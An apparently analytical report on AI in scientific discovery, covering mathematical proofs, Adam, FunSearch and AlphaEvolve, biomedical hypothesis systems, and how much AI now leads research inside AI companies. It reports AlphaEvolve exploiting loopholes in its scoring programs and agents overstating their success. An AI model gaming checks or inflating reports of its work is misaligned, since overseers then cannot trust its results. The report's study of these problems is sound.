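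At least one step that human mathematicians take was skipped. A mathematician normally has to understand a proof and explain it to others before they accept it. Buckmaster, who worked with Alpöge on problems related to Navier–Stokes, called the first AI-generated proof that Alpöge sent him the most horrendous he had ever read. Alpöge says he announced the Riemann proof before mastering much of the mathematics around it. AI's score on a test of explaining mathematics could have stayed below the threshold through all of these discoveries. Its score on a strict replication test could have too, since the best agent still fully reproduced only 14% of papers in October.

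Autonomy did not increase steadily with difficulty either. In May, a model seems to have found the unit distance construction with little help, and most of the October results came from a single prompt. But people repeatedly redirected the agents that solved Navier–Stokes, and the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem of all, involved more mathematical guidance from a person than any of the others. Ranking these results by how independently AI worked would give a very different order from the one in the table.

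The partial results on the Riemann hypothesis also show how easy it is to misread a warning. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said in August that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. This was reasonable as a statement about the mathematics, because proving that more of the zeros lie on the line doesn't lead naturally to a proof for all of them. But the result also showed that the model could beat decades of human work on a closely related question, so it was more likely to help solve the main one, even if it had to use a completely different method.

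### Who chose the questions

Every major result in the table answers an open problem that people had already posed, usually decades earlier, and had often identified as worth solving. OpenAI could give a model 4,000 open problems only because mathematicians had spent generations collecting them.

The August result on the zeta function comes closest to an exception. Claude was supposed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and instead made progress on a different question, the share of zeros on the critical line. MIT's Andrew Sutherland thought this showed that AI could do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it", according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Claude did have to notice which of its ideas were useful. But the share of zeros was a standard measure that people had been improving for decades, so Claude moved from one posed problem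 to a related one. That requires some judgment, but much less than inventing a worthwhile question.

AI may also be choosing smaller questions on the way to a set goal. OpenAI's October release includes a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that this proof depends on two other new results from the release. If the model identified the need for those two results without being told, it did a little of what mathematicians do when they build a theory. OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the results, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

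Computers have been making up conjectures for much longer than they have been proving important ones. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote a program called Graffiti that proposed relationships between properties of networks, and mathematicians published proofs of some of them. A more recent project, the Ramanujan Machine, searches for new formulas for constants such as π. Both check candidates against examples or numerical values and keep the ones that seem to hold. So producing plausible conjectures can't be the last skill AI acquires. Recognising which conjectures would matter if true is harder, and in both projects people mostly made that judgment.

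Tests of mathematical ability barely measure this. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* listed making interesting conjectures, generalising known results and applying a technique to an unrelated field among the abilities it could not measure. The later discoveries are at least some evidence about applying techniques across fields, because several of them combined existing methods in new ways, but they are little evidence about making conjectures. Whoever gave a model one of the famous problems had already supplied the question, as FrontierMath, the Olympiad and First Proof also do.

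Researchers could test this by having a model propose a few dozen conjectures in an active field, mixing them with conjectures from recent papers, and asking specialists which ones they would spend a month on. The ratings would probably be as unreliable as the novelty ratings of research ideas. Counting how many of the conjectures other mathematicians were using a few years later would be a better measure, but the result would come too late to serve as a warning.

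## Discoveries in laboratory science and by program search

A robot called Adam found new facts about yeast genes in the 2000s, more than ten years before language models could handle school word problems. These discoveries came early even though a claim about a living cell needs an experiment, while a computer can check a formal proof line by line. King, who led the project, calls Adam the first machine to discover something new through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment.

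### Adam, the robot scientist

Adam worked on orphan enzymes. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and a gene holds the instructions for making it. An enzyme is an orphan if biologists think that yeast has it, because the reaction seems to happen there, but don't know which gene encodes it. Adam's loop, which King, Rowland and colleagues describe in *The Automation of Science* (2009), had five main steps:

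1. Adam searched a model of yeast metabolism for enzymes without a gene. The model consisted of logical statements about roughly 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals.
2. It looked up which genes encode the same enzyme in other organisms and searched yeast for genes with similar sequences. Each match became a hypothesis, such as "gene YER152C encodes this enzyme".
3. It deduced a consequence that it could test. If the hypothesis was right, yeast without that gene should respond differently to certain nutrients, and the model showed which ones.
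4. Robot arms took the altered yeast from a freezer, grew it with and without the nutrient alongside normal yeast, and measured its growth at least every half hour.
5. Software tested whether the missing gene had changed the growth curves. Adam could then use the result to update its model and start again.

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes, and 18 of them produced statistically significant differences in growth. Biologists had already published strong evidence for five of those 18, and a sixth had a plausible rival explanation, which left 12 new results. The team tested three of Adam's conclusions more directly by purifying the proteins and measuring what they did. All three held up, and two were among the 12. King and colleagues call the new knowledge modest but not trivial, since it may have solved a 50-year-old puzzle about how yeast makes the amino acid lysine.

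Adam couldn't read papers and its database was incomplete, so it tested hypotheses that biologists had already confirmed. People discovered the overlap only when they searched the literature afterwards.

Adam also couldn't reason about anything outside its model. It concluded that one gene encodes the enzyme glutaminase, and the estimated probability of getting such a clear result by chance was below 1 in 10,000. But *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) explains that the gene also makes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could have produced the same growth pattern. Adam's model left out that kind of regulation, so Adam couldn't consider this alternative. Repeating the experiment wouldn't have helped, because the measurements were fine and only the interpretation was in doubt.

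People supplied in advance the skills that Adam lacked. They chose orphan enzymes as the problem and wrote the software that formed the hypotheses. Two biologists helped to build the model of metabolism and set the growth conditions, according to the University of Cambridge. Adam's work therefore wasn't open-ended discovery. But it clearly shows that a machine can find and confirm something new without being able to read papers or reason generally, since Adam would have scored zero on nearly every test in the earlier sections.

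Before Adam made new discoveries, its software rediscovered known links between genes and enzymes in a single pathway, as Sparkes and colleagues describe. This simpler task was a good precursor test for Adam because the later task was almost the same, except that the links were not yet known. The test would have been useless for predicting what any other system could do.

### FunSearch

In program search, which needs no laboratory, people write a program that scores possible solutions, and a language model writes code to get a high score. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced a system of this kind called FunSearch. It gives the model two of the better programs so far and prompts it to write another. A computer runs the new program, scores it and stores it if it works. FunSearch keeps the programs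 in separate groups so that they don't all become alike, and every four hours it replaces the worse half of the groups with copies of the best programs from the others.

One of FunSearch's results concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, chosen so that no three lie on a line, where lines can wrap around the edges. In two dimensions the grid has nine points, and the largest cap set has four. In eight dimensions the grid has 6,561 points, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, which was larger than any that mathematicians knew of.

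The model wrote only a small part of the program, the function that assigns each point a priority. People had already written the part that builds the set by repeatedly adding the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch used about a million samples from the model, and just 4 of 140 runs found the 512-point set. At that rate, someone who tried ten runs would have had about a one in four chance of finding it, and could easily have concluded that the method didn't work.

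The scoring program checked the model's output, as a proof checker would, so the model didn't have to be reliable or judge its own work. The model didn't need to know the literature either, since anyone could compare 512 with the existing record. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the model used little information about the problem and mainly supplied varied, valid programs with an occasional interesting idea. Doing that takes much weaker abilities than proposing good hypotheses.

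People still did most of the interpretation. In related work on how fast cap sets grow as dimensions are added, FunSearch raised the proven minimum rate from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read its program and noticed a symmetry they hadn't asked for. When they restricted the search to solutions with that symmetry, the minimum rose to 2.2202. About four fifths of the total improvement came after people noticed the symmetry.

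### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind announced a more powerful successor, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, compare the two systems:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that the model can change | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Time allowed to score a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips at once |
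| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Does a stronger model help? | No | Yes |

The last row matters for anyone looking for a precursor. FunSearch didn't benefit from a larger model, so a rising score for general ability wouldn't have given any particular warning of its discoveries. For AlphaEvolve, model quality matters more as problems get harder. Georgiev and colleagues beat the published record on an easy problem with a cheap model for a few dollars, but the same model couldn't find the most elaborate constructions on a harder one.

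Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, from 1969, needed 49. The company also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known solution for about 75% of them and improved on it for 20%.

People posed all of these open problems and also helped solve them. Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. Sometimes a little help was enough. On one problem, it produced only weak constructions until the researchers told it how good a known construction was, without explaining how to build it. It then improved immediately and eventually matched the known result. Just knowing that a better answer exists can evidently be a big advantage, and nobody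 knows that at the start of a real discovery.

Someone also has to write a scoring program that the model can't exploit. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve find loopholes in theirs, for instance when the scoring program checked a condition only at certain points instead of everywhere. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, calls this "meaningless progress". In one example, a program got a high score by returning a type of data that the scorer wasn't written to handle.

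Since then, AI has taken over more of the search. In AlphaEvolve, people designed the procedure that decides which programs to keep and build on. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes a system in which an agent makes those decisions, though a separate verifier still scores the results.

### Biomedical hypotheses tested in the laboratory

Newer biomedical systems have almost the opposite skills to Adam's. They can read papers on any disease and propose what to test, but people run the experiments. The two best-known examples, Google's Co-Scientist and a system called Robin, both appeared in *Nature* in May 2026.

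*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes a system that starts from a researcher's goal and any earlier evidence. Several agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament, and the system then develops the best ones. Google and its collaborators tested it on three problems.

Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs, alone and in combination, as possible new treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Researchers tested the suggestions on cells in the laboratory. Scripps AI Enablement's *Co-Scientist (Google)* reports that some of the drugs selectively killed cells at doses realistic for patients.

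For liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, Co-Scientist recommended three types of drug that affect how cells switch genes on and off. Scientists tried them on organoids, small clusters of human liver tissue grown in the laboratory, and two types reduced fibrosis. Co-Scientist also guided the steps of the experiments, according to *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*. Two out of three is a good success rate, but three is a very small sample, and nothing shows how many a specialist would have got right with the same effort.

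The last problem was how certain genes spread between bacteria and make them resistant to antibiotics. Co-Scientist proposed a mechanism that a team at Imperial College London had already discovered but not yet published. This is good evidence that the system can form a correct hypothesis, because it couldn't have copied the answer from a paper. But it isn't a discovery, because the people who posed the question already knew the answer. It resembles Adam's early rediscoveries, except that Co-Scientist wasn't built for that one task.

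Robin did more of the research cycle. It identified a process in retinal cells that a treatment might target, and proposed a drug that nobody had previously suggested for the eye disease. It also proposed follow-up studies of how the drug worked, which led to possible new drug targets, according to Nature Asia (2026). Tests on cells supported the proposal, but Clinical Laboratory International (2026) describes the laboratory evidence for both systems as preliminary. None of these drugs has yet been shown to help patients with the disease, which would take further laboratory work and then clinical trials.

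Reviewers disagree about how independent these systems are. Wei and colleagues classify both as full autonomous discovery, in which AI conducts the entire research cycle with minimal human help. King's survey describes them as only partly automated, because they can't carry out experiments. King's description fits the evidence better, since people chose the disease and did the laboratory work in all of these cases, and the developers of both systems say that a scientist should always be involved.

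Adam could run and interpret experiments years before any machine could read the literature. Co-Scientist and Robin, which came later, can read the literature but can't run experiments. The order of these skills therefore depended on how people built each system, so a precursor test based on Adam's history would have measured the wrong skill in later systems.

### The cost of checking

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, argue that progress has been faster in some fields than in others because checking candidates takes less time and money in some fields. In mathematics and program search, a system can produce a huge number of candidates and check each one with almost no time or money. In biomedicine, every test takes time and money and gives only part of the answer.

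A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. If each test costs $c$ and the budget is $B$, a system can test $B/c$ hypotheses. To expect at least one success, the share of its hypotheses that are right, $p$, has to satisfy

$$p \ge \frac{c}{B}$$

Suppose the budget is $10,000. If each test costs a tenth of a cent of computing time, a system can test ten million ideas and needs only one to be right. If each test costs $1,000 in the laboratory, the system can test only ten, so it has to be a million times better at choosing hypotheses to get the same result.

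Noise makes this worse. If 10 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, an experiment that detects 80% of the true ones but gives a positive result for 5% of the false ones will produce 8 correct positives and about 50 incorrect ones. Most of the apparent discoveries will be wrong. A proof checker avoids this problem because it has practically no false positives.

Delayed results limit how quickly a system can learn from its mistakes. If a round of experiments takes two weeks, a system gets 26 rounds a year, while a program search can go through thousands in a day. The delay also limits training, because developers can reward a model for millions of correct answers in mathematics but can't wait for millions of laboratory results. Fang and colleagues therefore see learning from sparse, late and noisy feedback as one of the main abilities that biomedical systems still need.

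#### How well the argument fits the cases

Program search fits the argument well, but it also shows that easy checking isn't enough. AlphaEvolve failed to match the best known result on some of the 67 problems. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that it is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

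A system may also need a way to measure its progress toward an answer. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues considered theorem proving unsuitable for FunSearch because partial proofs are hard to score usefully. Models nevertheless proved famous theorems in 2026. The final check was easy in both cases, so the likely difference is that the newer models could identify promising unfinished arguments without an external score.

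Adam made discoveries in biology 14 years before FunSearch made them in mathematics, but this doesn't contradict the argument, because Adam avoided the usual obstacles in biology. Its robots could start a thousand small experiments a day, so it didn't matter much that each one took several days. Of its 20 hypotheses, 18 passed the growth test, an unusually high share, because people had built so much knowledge into the model that produced them. Few areas of biology have both such a complete model and an automatic test that can be run on this scale.

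Co-Scientist and Robin support the argument more directly. They have succeeded in tests on cells and organoids, which are cheap and fast by the standards of drug research. The most important question, whether the drugs work in patients, is also the most expensive to answer.

The comparison with mathematics may exaggerate the difference in ability, though, because slow experiments delay evidence of what a model can do as well as the discoveries themselves. *Nature* published the Co-Scientist results in May 2026, but Google had first described the system in early 2025. A hypothesis from a model released in November 2026 could still be waiting for its first experiment. The public record in biology therefore mostly covers older models, and the newest ones may already be better at forming hypotheses than that record shows.

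#### Skills that should come late in laboratory science

If Fang and colleagues are right, the last skills AI acquires in laboratory science should be the ones it doesn't need when results are easy to check. One is choosing which few hypotheses to test. Human experts were much better than models at knowing which of their predictions about experiments to trust, and a laboratory that can run only ten tests depends heavily on that judgment. Models can already beat experts at designing experiments that a computer runs and scores, but those results are easier to check than laboratory ones.

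Another skill is working out why an experiment failed. King lists the ability to tell a failed theory from a failed experiment among the things that more autonomous systems still need. For example, an experiment may fail because the hypothesis about a gene is wrong or because the yeast was contaminated. Sparkes and colleagues admitted that a person would notice a faulty instrument or a misplaced plate more easily than Adam would. A program search hardly needs this skill, because it can discard any program that crashes.

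The glutaminase result showed that systems also need to think of explanations nobody has given them. A more accurate measurement would only have made Adam more confident. King argues that AI will also have to recognise when its instruments are inadequate and invent new kinds of experiment. No system in this section did that, because people had decided beforehand what each one could measure.

AI systems should learn to read papers and propose plausible hypotheses relatively early, because developers can train and test those skills on text. Co-Scientist and Robin can already do both, so these skills can't give much further warning of independent discovery in the laboratory.

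The argument also implies that AI should make its first largely independent laboratory discoveries in fields where robots can run thousands of cheap tests, such as yeast genetics or enzyme screening, and only later in fields such as human ageing, where one experiment can take years. If the order were reversed, how easy results are to check would be a poor guide to what comes next.

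## Research carried out inside AI companies

Ideas in AI research are usually easy to check, because a computer can run the experiment and often score the result. If AI makes progress first where ideas are easiest to check, AI companies should see their own research change early. Their staff also use the strongest models, often before release. Company reports therefore show which tasks people hand over to AI in real work, although each company chooses what to publish.

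### Which tasks AI took over first

Writing code came first. Early models offered code completion, suggesting the next few lines as a person typed, and people still did nearly all of the work. Before February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's code, according to The Decoder. Its share had passed 80% by mid-2026. It was over 90% in September, as Infobae reported from a securities filing in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The later steps are harder to date:

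| Work | Measure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Writing most production code | Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's code, and later over 90% | Mid-2026 and September 2026 |
| Running experiments | Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached their highest level since January 2025 | August 2026 |
| Carrying out well-defined research tasks | OpenAI declared that it had an "automated research intern" | September 2026 |
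| Leading research work under supervision | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February | August 2026 |
| Choosing directions | High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents wrote | August 2026 |

The number of experiments is weak evidence about AI because OpenAI's computing power also grew. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has better evidence on the middle of the sequence. It sorts the text that coding agents produced for OpenAI's researchers into six phases of work: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring training runs. Researchers also asked colleagues for technical help less often, and one team stopped its help sessions.

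This count might understate planning, since a direction that takes one sentence to choose can take thousands of lines of code to carry out. But OpenAI also reports that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. Agents needed help with execution too, and people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Anthropic's customers divide the work in a similar way. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

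Some signs suggest that the boundary is moving. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's success rate rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Choosing the next step is part of research judgment, but the researcher had already chosen the project. The result could also depend on which points Anthropic picked, because a model will look good at points where people chose badly.

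Whether replication came before AI-led research at Anthropic depends on how strictly replication is tested. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls reproducing research a prerequisite for original research, and cites CORE-Bench, on which models went from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months. That happened before Claude led much research at Anthropic, but CORE-Bench supplies the original code and data. *PaperBenchX* is a stricter test, and Claude Fable 5.1 fully reproduced only 12 of 93 papers on it in October 2026, when Claude was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development.

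### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the company aimed to build an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI said it had met the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

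Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met the goal by its own metrics. The goal's definition has no pass mark, such as a success rate on tasks of a few days, so outsiders can't check the claim. The most quoted figure in the announcement is 3.1 workdays of agent work for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full workday to the total.

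Meeting the intern goal would have given little or no warning of mathematical discovery. OpenAI declared the goal met almost four months after one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, and two days before it announced the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

An intern in this sense also works on questions that people supply, so reaching the goal says little about open-ended discovery. Inventing a new method is still much harder for agents. When Epoch AI asked them to find a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper, their best efforts achieved 15% of its gains, according to Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*

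### How Anthropic measured the work that Claude led

Anthropic published the 26% estimate in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, covered it in the English-language press. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including messages and documents.
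2. It grouped them into 542 types of task at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type and how much of the work AI did.
4. A separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation.

The grades use an Epoch AI scale that runs from level 0, where AI isn't involved, to level 5, where AI works without people. At the levels between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. At level 4, AI can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person only supervises. Claude collaborated on or led over 90% of the work in August, and none of it reached level 5.

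The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate how much Claude improved. A task counts only once Claude leads it rather than collaborates on it, so if many tasks were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all across it. The share of work at "collaborates" or above might have risen much earlier and more gradually.

Using Claude to measure Claude's contribution can bias the result in several ways. A grader that works from written records will tend to miss the researcher's part, because an agent leaves a full record of what it did, while a researcher may drop an idea without writing anything down. Agents also overstate their success, as they did on *RECLAIM*, so a grader that trusts their reports will give AI too much credit. The second copy of Claude doesn't solve this, because it probably shares the first one's blind spots. If a company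 changes its grading model between two measurements, that change may cause part of the apparent trend.

The size of these biases is unknown. Anthropic could estimate it by asking staff to grade a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's grades, or by having another company's model repeat the grading, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues did for AI-written papers.

Human ratings can also be unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence of low risk and concluded that it gave little evidence either way. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work.

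### Why more code doesn't mean equally fast progress

Share of code, share of work led and speed of progress can move very differently. A simple formula known as Amdahl's law shows why. If AI makes a fraction $p$ of the work $s$ times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a researcher spends half their time writing code, and AI makes that part eight times as fast. The whole job then goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the job would go only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before.

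By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code as before, though Anthropic thought this overstated the gain in productivity. A commenter on a post by Kwa, a METR researcher, pointed out that under a strict bottleneck like the one above, code output could at most double. Some of the extra code must therefore have gone into work that people wouldn't have bothered with before. Another commenter said their team could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often. Infobae reports that by the third quarter, daily code per engineer was over 45 times the 2024 level.

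The share of work led by AI has a different limitation, which is that it depends on how the company weights tasks. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but most of them are short, it may save researchers only a tenth of their time. A task Claude leads also may not be finished any sooner, because a person may have to check the result.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the best outside estimate of speed. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

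Most of the public evidence comes from a version of Epoch AI's general index, on which Anthropic's scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With other developers' models included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Estimates of acceleration rely entirely on the distances between scores on such an index, and those distances depend on modelling assumptions.

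METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has gone from 1 to 2 units a year, it would be about 1.2 units without the extra help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. But outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

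Anthropic's statements show how wording can hide a result like this. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was more than twofold.

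#### From faster models to faster researchers

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double overall progress. Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods. Suppose progress used to be 10 units a year, 4 from compute and 6 from methods. To reach 20 units without faster growth in compute, methods have to contribute 16, about 2.7 times as much as before.

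Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of progress in methods is

$$M = \sqrt{L \times E}$$

where $L$ is research labour and $E$ is computing power for experiments. With $E$ unchanged, making $M$ 2.7 times as large takes about 7 times as much labour. Cotra raises her own estimate to about 10 because the easier ideas run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

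One company can truthfully report, for roughly the same period, 45 times as much code, researchers who feel they work 12 times as fast, and models that improve twice as fast. The match between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it looks, because the formula is a rough assumption and METR had already found that such self-reports are unreliable.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind also reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code. But Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although some components were becoming automated. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind attributed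 its newest model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). This could be consistent with the October report, although the two seem to conflict. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing much of the work that keeps progress at its old rate. Alternatively, the company may have sped up since October. The interview includes no measurements that could distinguish these explanations, so the October report is still the better evidence.

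Google DeepMind and Anthropic differ less than the headlines suggest. At both companies, AI writes most of the code and people direct most of the work. The companies disagree about whether the pace of work has changed, but METR's range for Anthropic includes a fairly small change.

### Rapid acceleration or bottlenecks

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, brought together people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society to discuss these questions. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected AI research to become highly automated and lead quickly to systems far beyond human ability. The other expected slower progress that levels off while AI still falls short of people in some important areas.

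The report describes four ways in which automation could proceed and, separately, a list of indicators. Each indicator is most useful for testing one or two of the four:

| Model | What happens | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does more and more of the work, and the gain in productivity grows from perhaps 20% to 10 times, then 100 times | Whether training methods improve at an increasing rate, and how far internal models are ahead of public ones |
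| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the work, but each improvement contributes too little to the next | Whether progress slows even as companies delegate larger tasks |
| Amdahl's law | Tasks that AI can't do limit the overall pace | Performance on messy tasks and on learning new skills while working |
| Expanding pie | Further progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution | Which new tasks researchers take on, and whom companies hire |

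Toner and colleagues also arrange AI research tasks in levels of roughly increasing difficulty: engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and finally strategy and leadership. So far, companies have handed work to AI in an order that fits this ranking. But Toner and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking has a serious weakness as a warning system, because there may be little evidence of progress on the highest levels until shortly before full automation. They suggest timing how long AI takes to get through each lower level, but this assumes that the last levels resemble the earlier ones, and the two groups disagree about whether they do.

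New evidence may not settle the argument, because each group can explain away results that favour the other. In the report's example, people who expect slow progress might point out that models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, and people who expect fast progress could answer that better software will soon fix that. Likewise, if AI takes over a growing share of tasks, sceptics can say those tasks were the easiest to specify and check.

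The company reports of late 2026 don't settle this disagreement. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year, which supports the first group. But its estimate covers well-specified tasks, so it doesn't rule out a bottleneck in the messy ones. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. Google DeepMind's steady trend is what the second group would predict, although the first group could say that the company's acceleration hasn't started yet.

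Participants also disagreed about how much automated AI research would matter in other fields. Some thought a system that could do AI research could do most other things. Others thought it would need new data and slow trial and error in each new field. If the second group is right, AI could make independent discoveries about AI well before it makes them in biology, and people outside the companies would have some time to respond, provided they knew what was happening inside.

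Of the proposed indicators, the amount of computing power a company uses for experiments designed by AI, compared with those designed by people, comes closest to measuring open-ended discovery. A company that trusted AI to choose its research questions would have to commit expensive chips to them, but it could have AI write 90% of its code without trusting it that much.

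## What forecasters expected before the discoveries came

Most forecasters have to work from published scores. If those scores gave warning of major discoveries, people who followed them closely should have expected the discoveries. The best-documented test of this is a question about the Millennium Prize Problems that a large panel answered a year before AI solved one of the problems.

### The expert panel's forecasts

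The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey. The panel's 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel also has superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) covers answers given between August 18 and September 15, 2025, by 277 of the experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

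The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. Superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts to the experts.

The median answers for 2027 and 2030 both imply a chance of 4% or 5% a year, rising to about 7% a year in the 2030s. So the panel gave roughly a one in twenty chance to something that happened within twelve months. These yearly figures are approximate because the median at each date can come from a different person.

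The question's rules complicate the comparison, because a problem counts as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, at least two years after publication. A solution from September 2026 therefore can't count before late 2028, so the correct answer for 2027 will be "no". Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he noticed this rule. He gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Many panellists with low forecasts also mentioned the rule, but the median expert can't have relied on it much, because their 10% forecast for 2027 is far too high if it applies.

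One event doesn't prove that a 20% forecast was unreasonable, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower scores are better. If the institute accepts the solution by 2030, the median expert will score 0.64 and Mayland 0.36, compared with 0.25 for someone who answered 50%.

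### The reasons panellists gave

Panellists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Mayland called this statement the biggest influence on his forecast. Hassabis was roughly right about the timing, but the solution came from OpenAI, which announced it less than two months after that period ended.

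Other panellists with high forecasts based them on skills AI had already shown, citing gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and rising scores on FrontierMath. They also argued that mathematics suits AI because people can verify the results.

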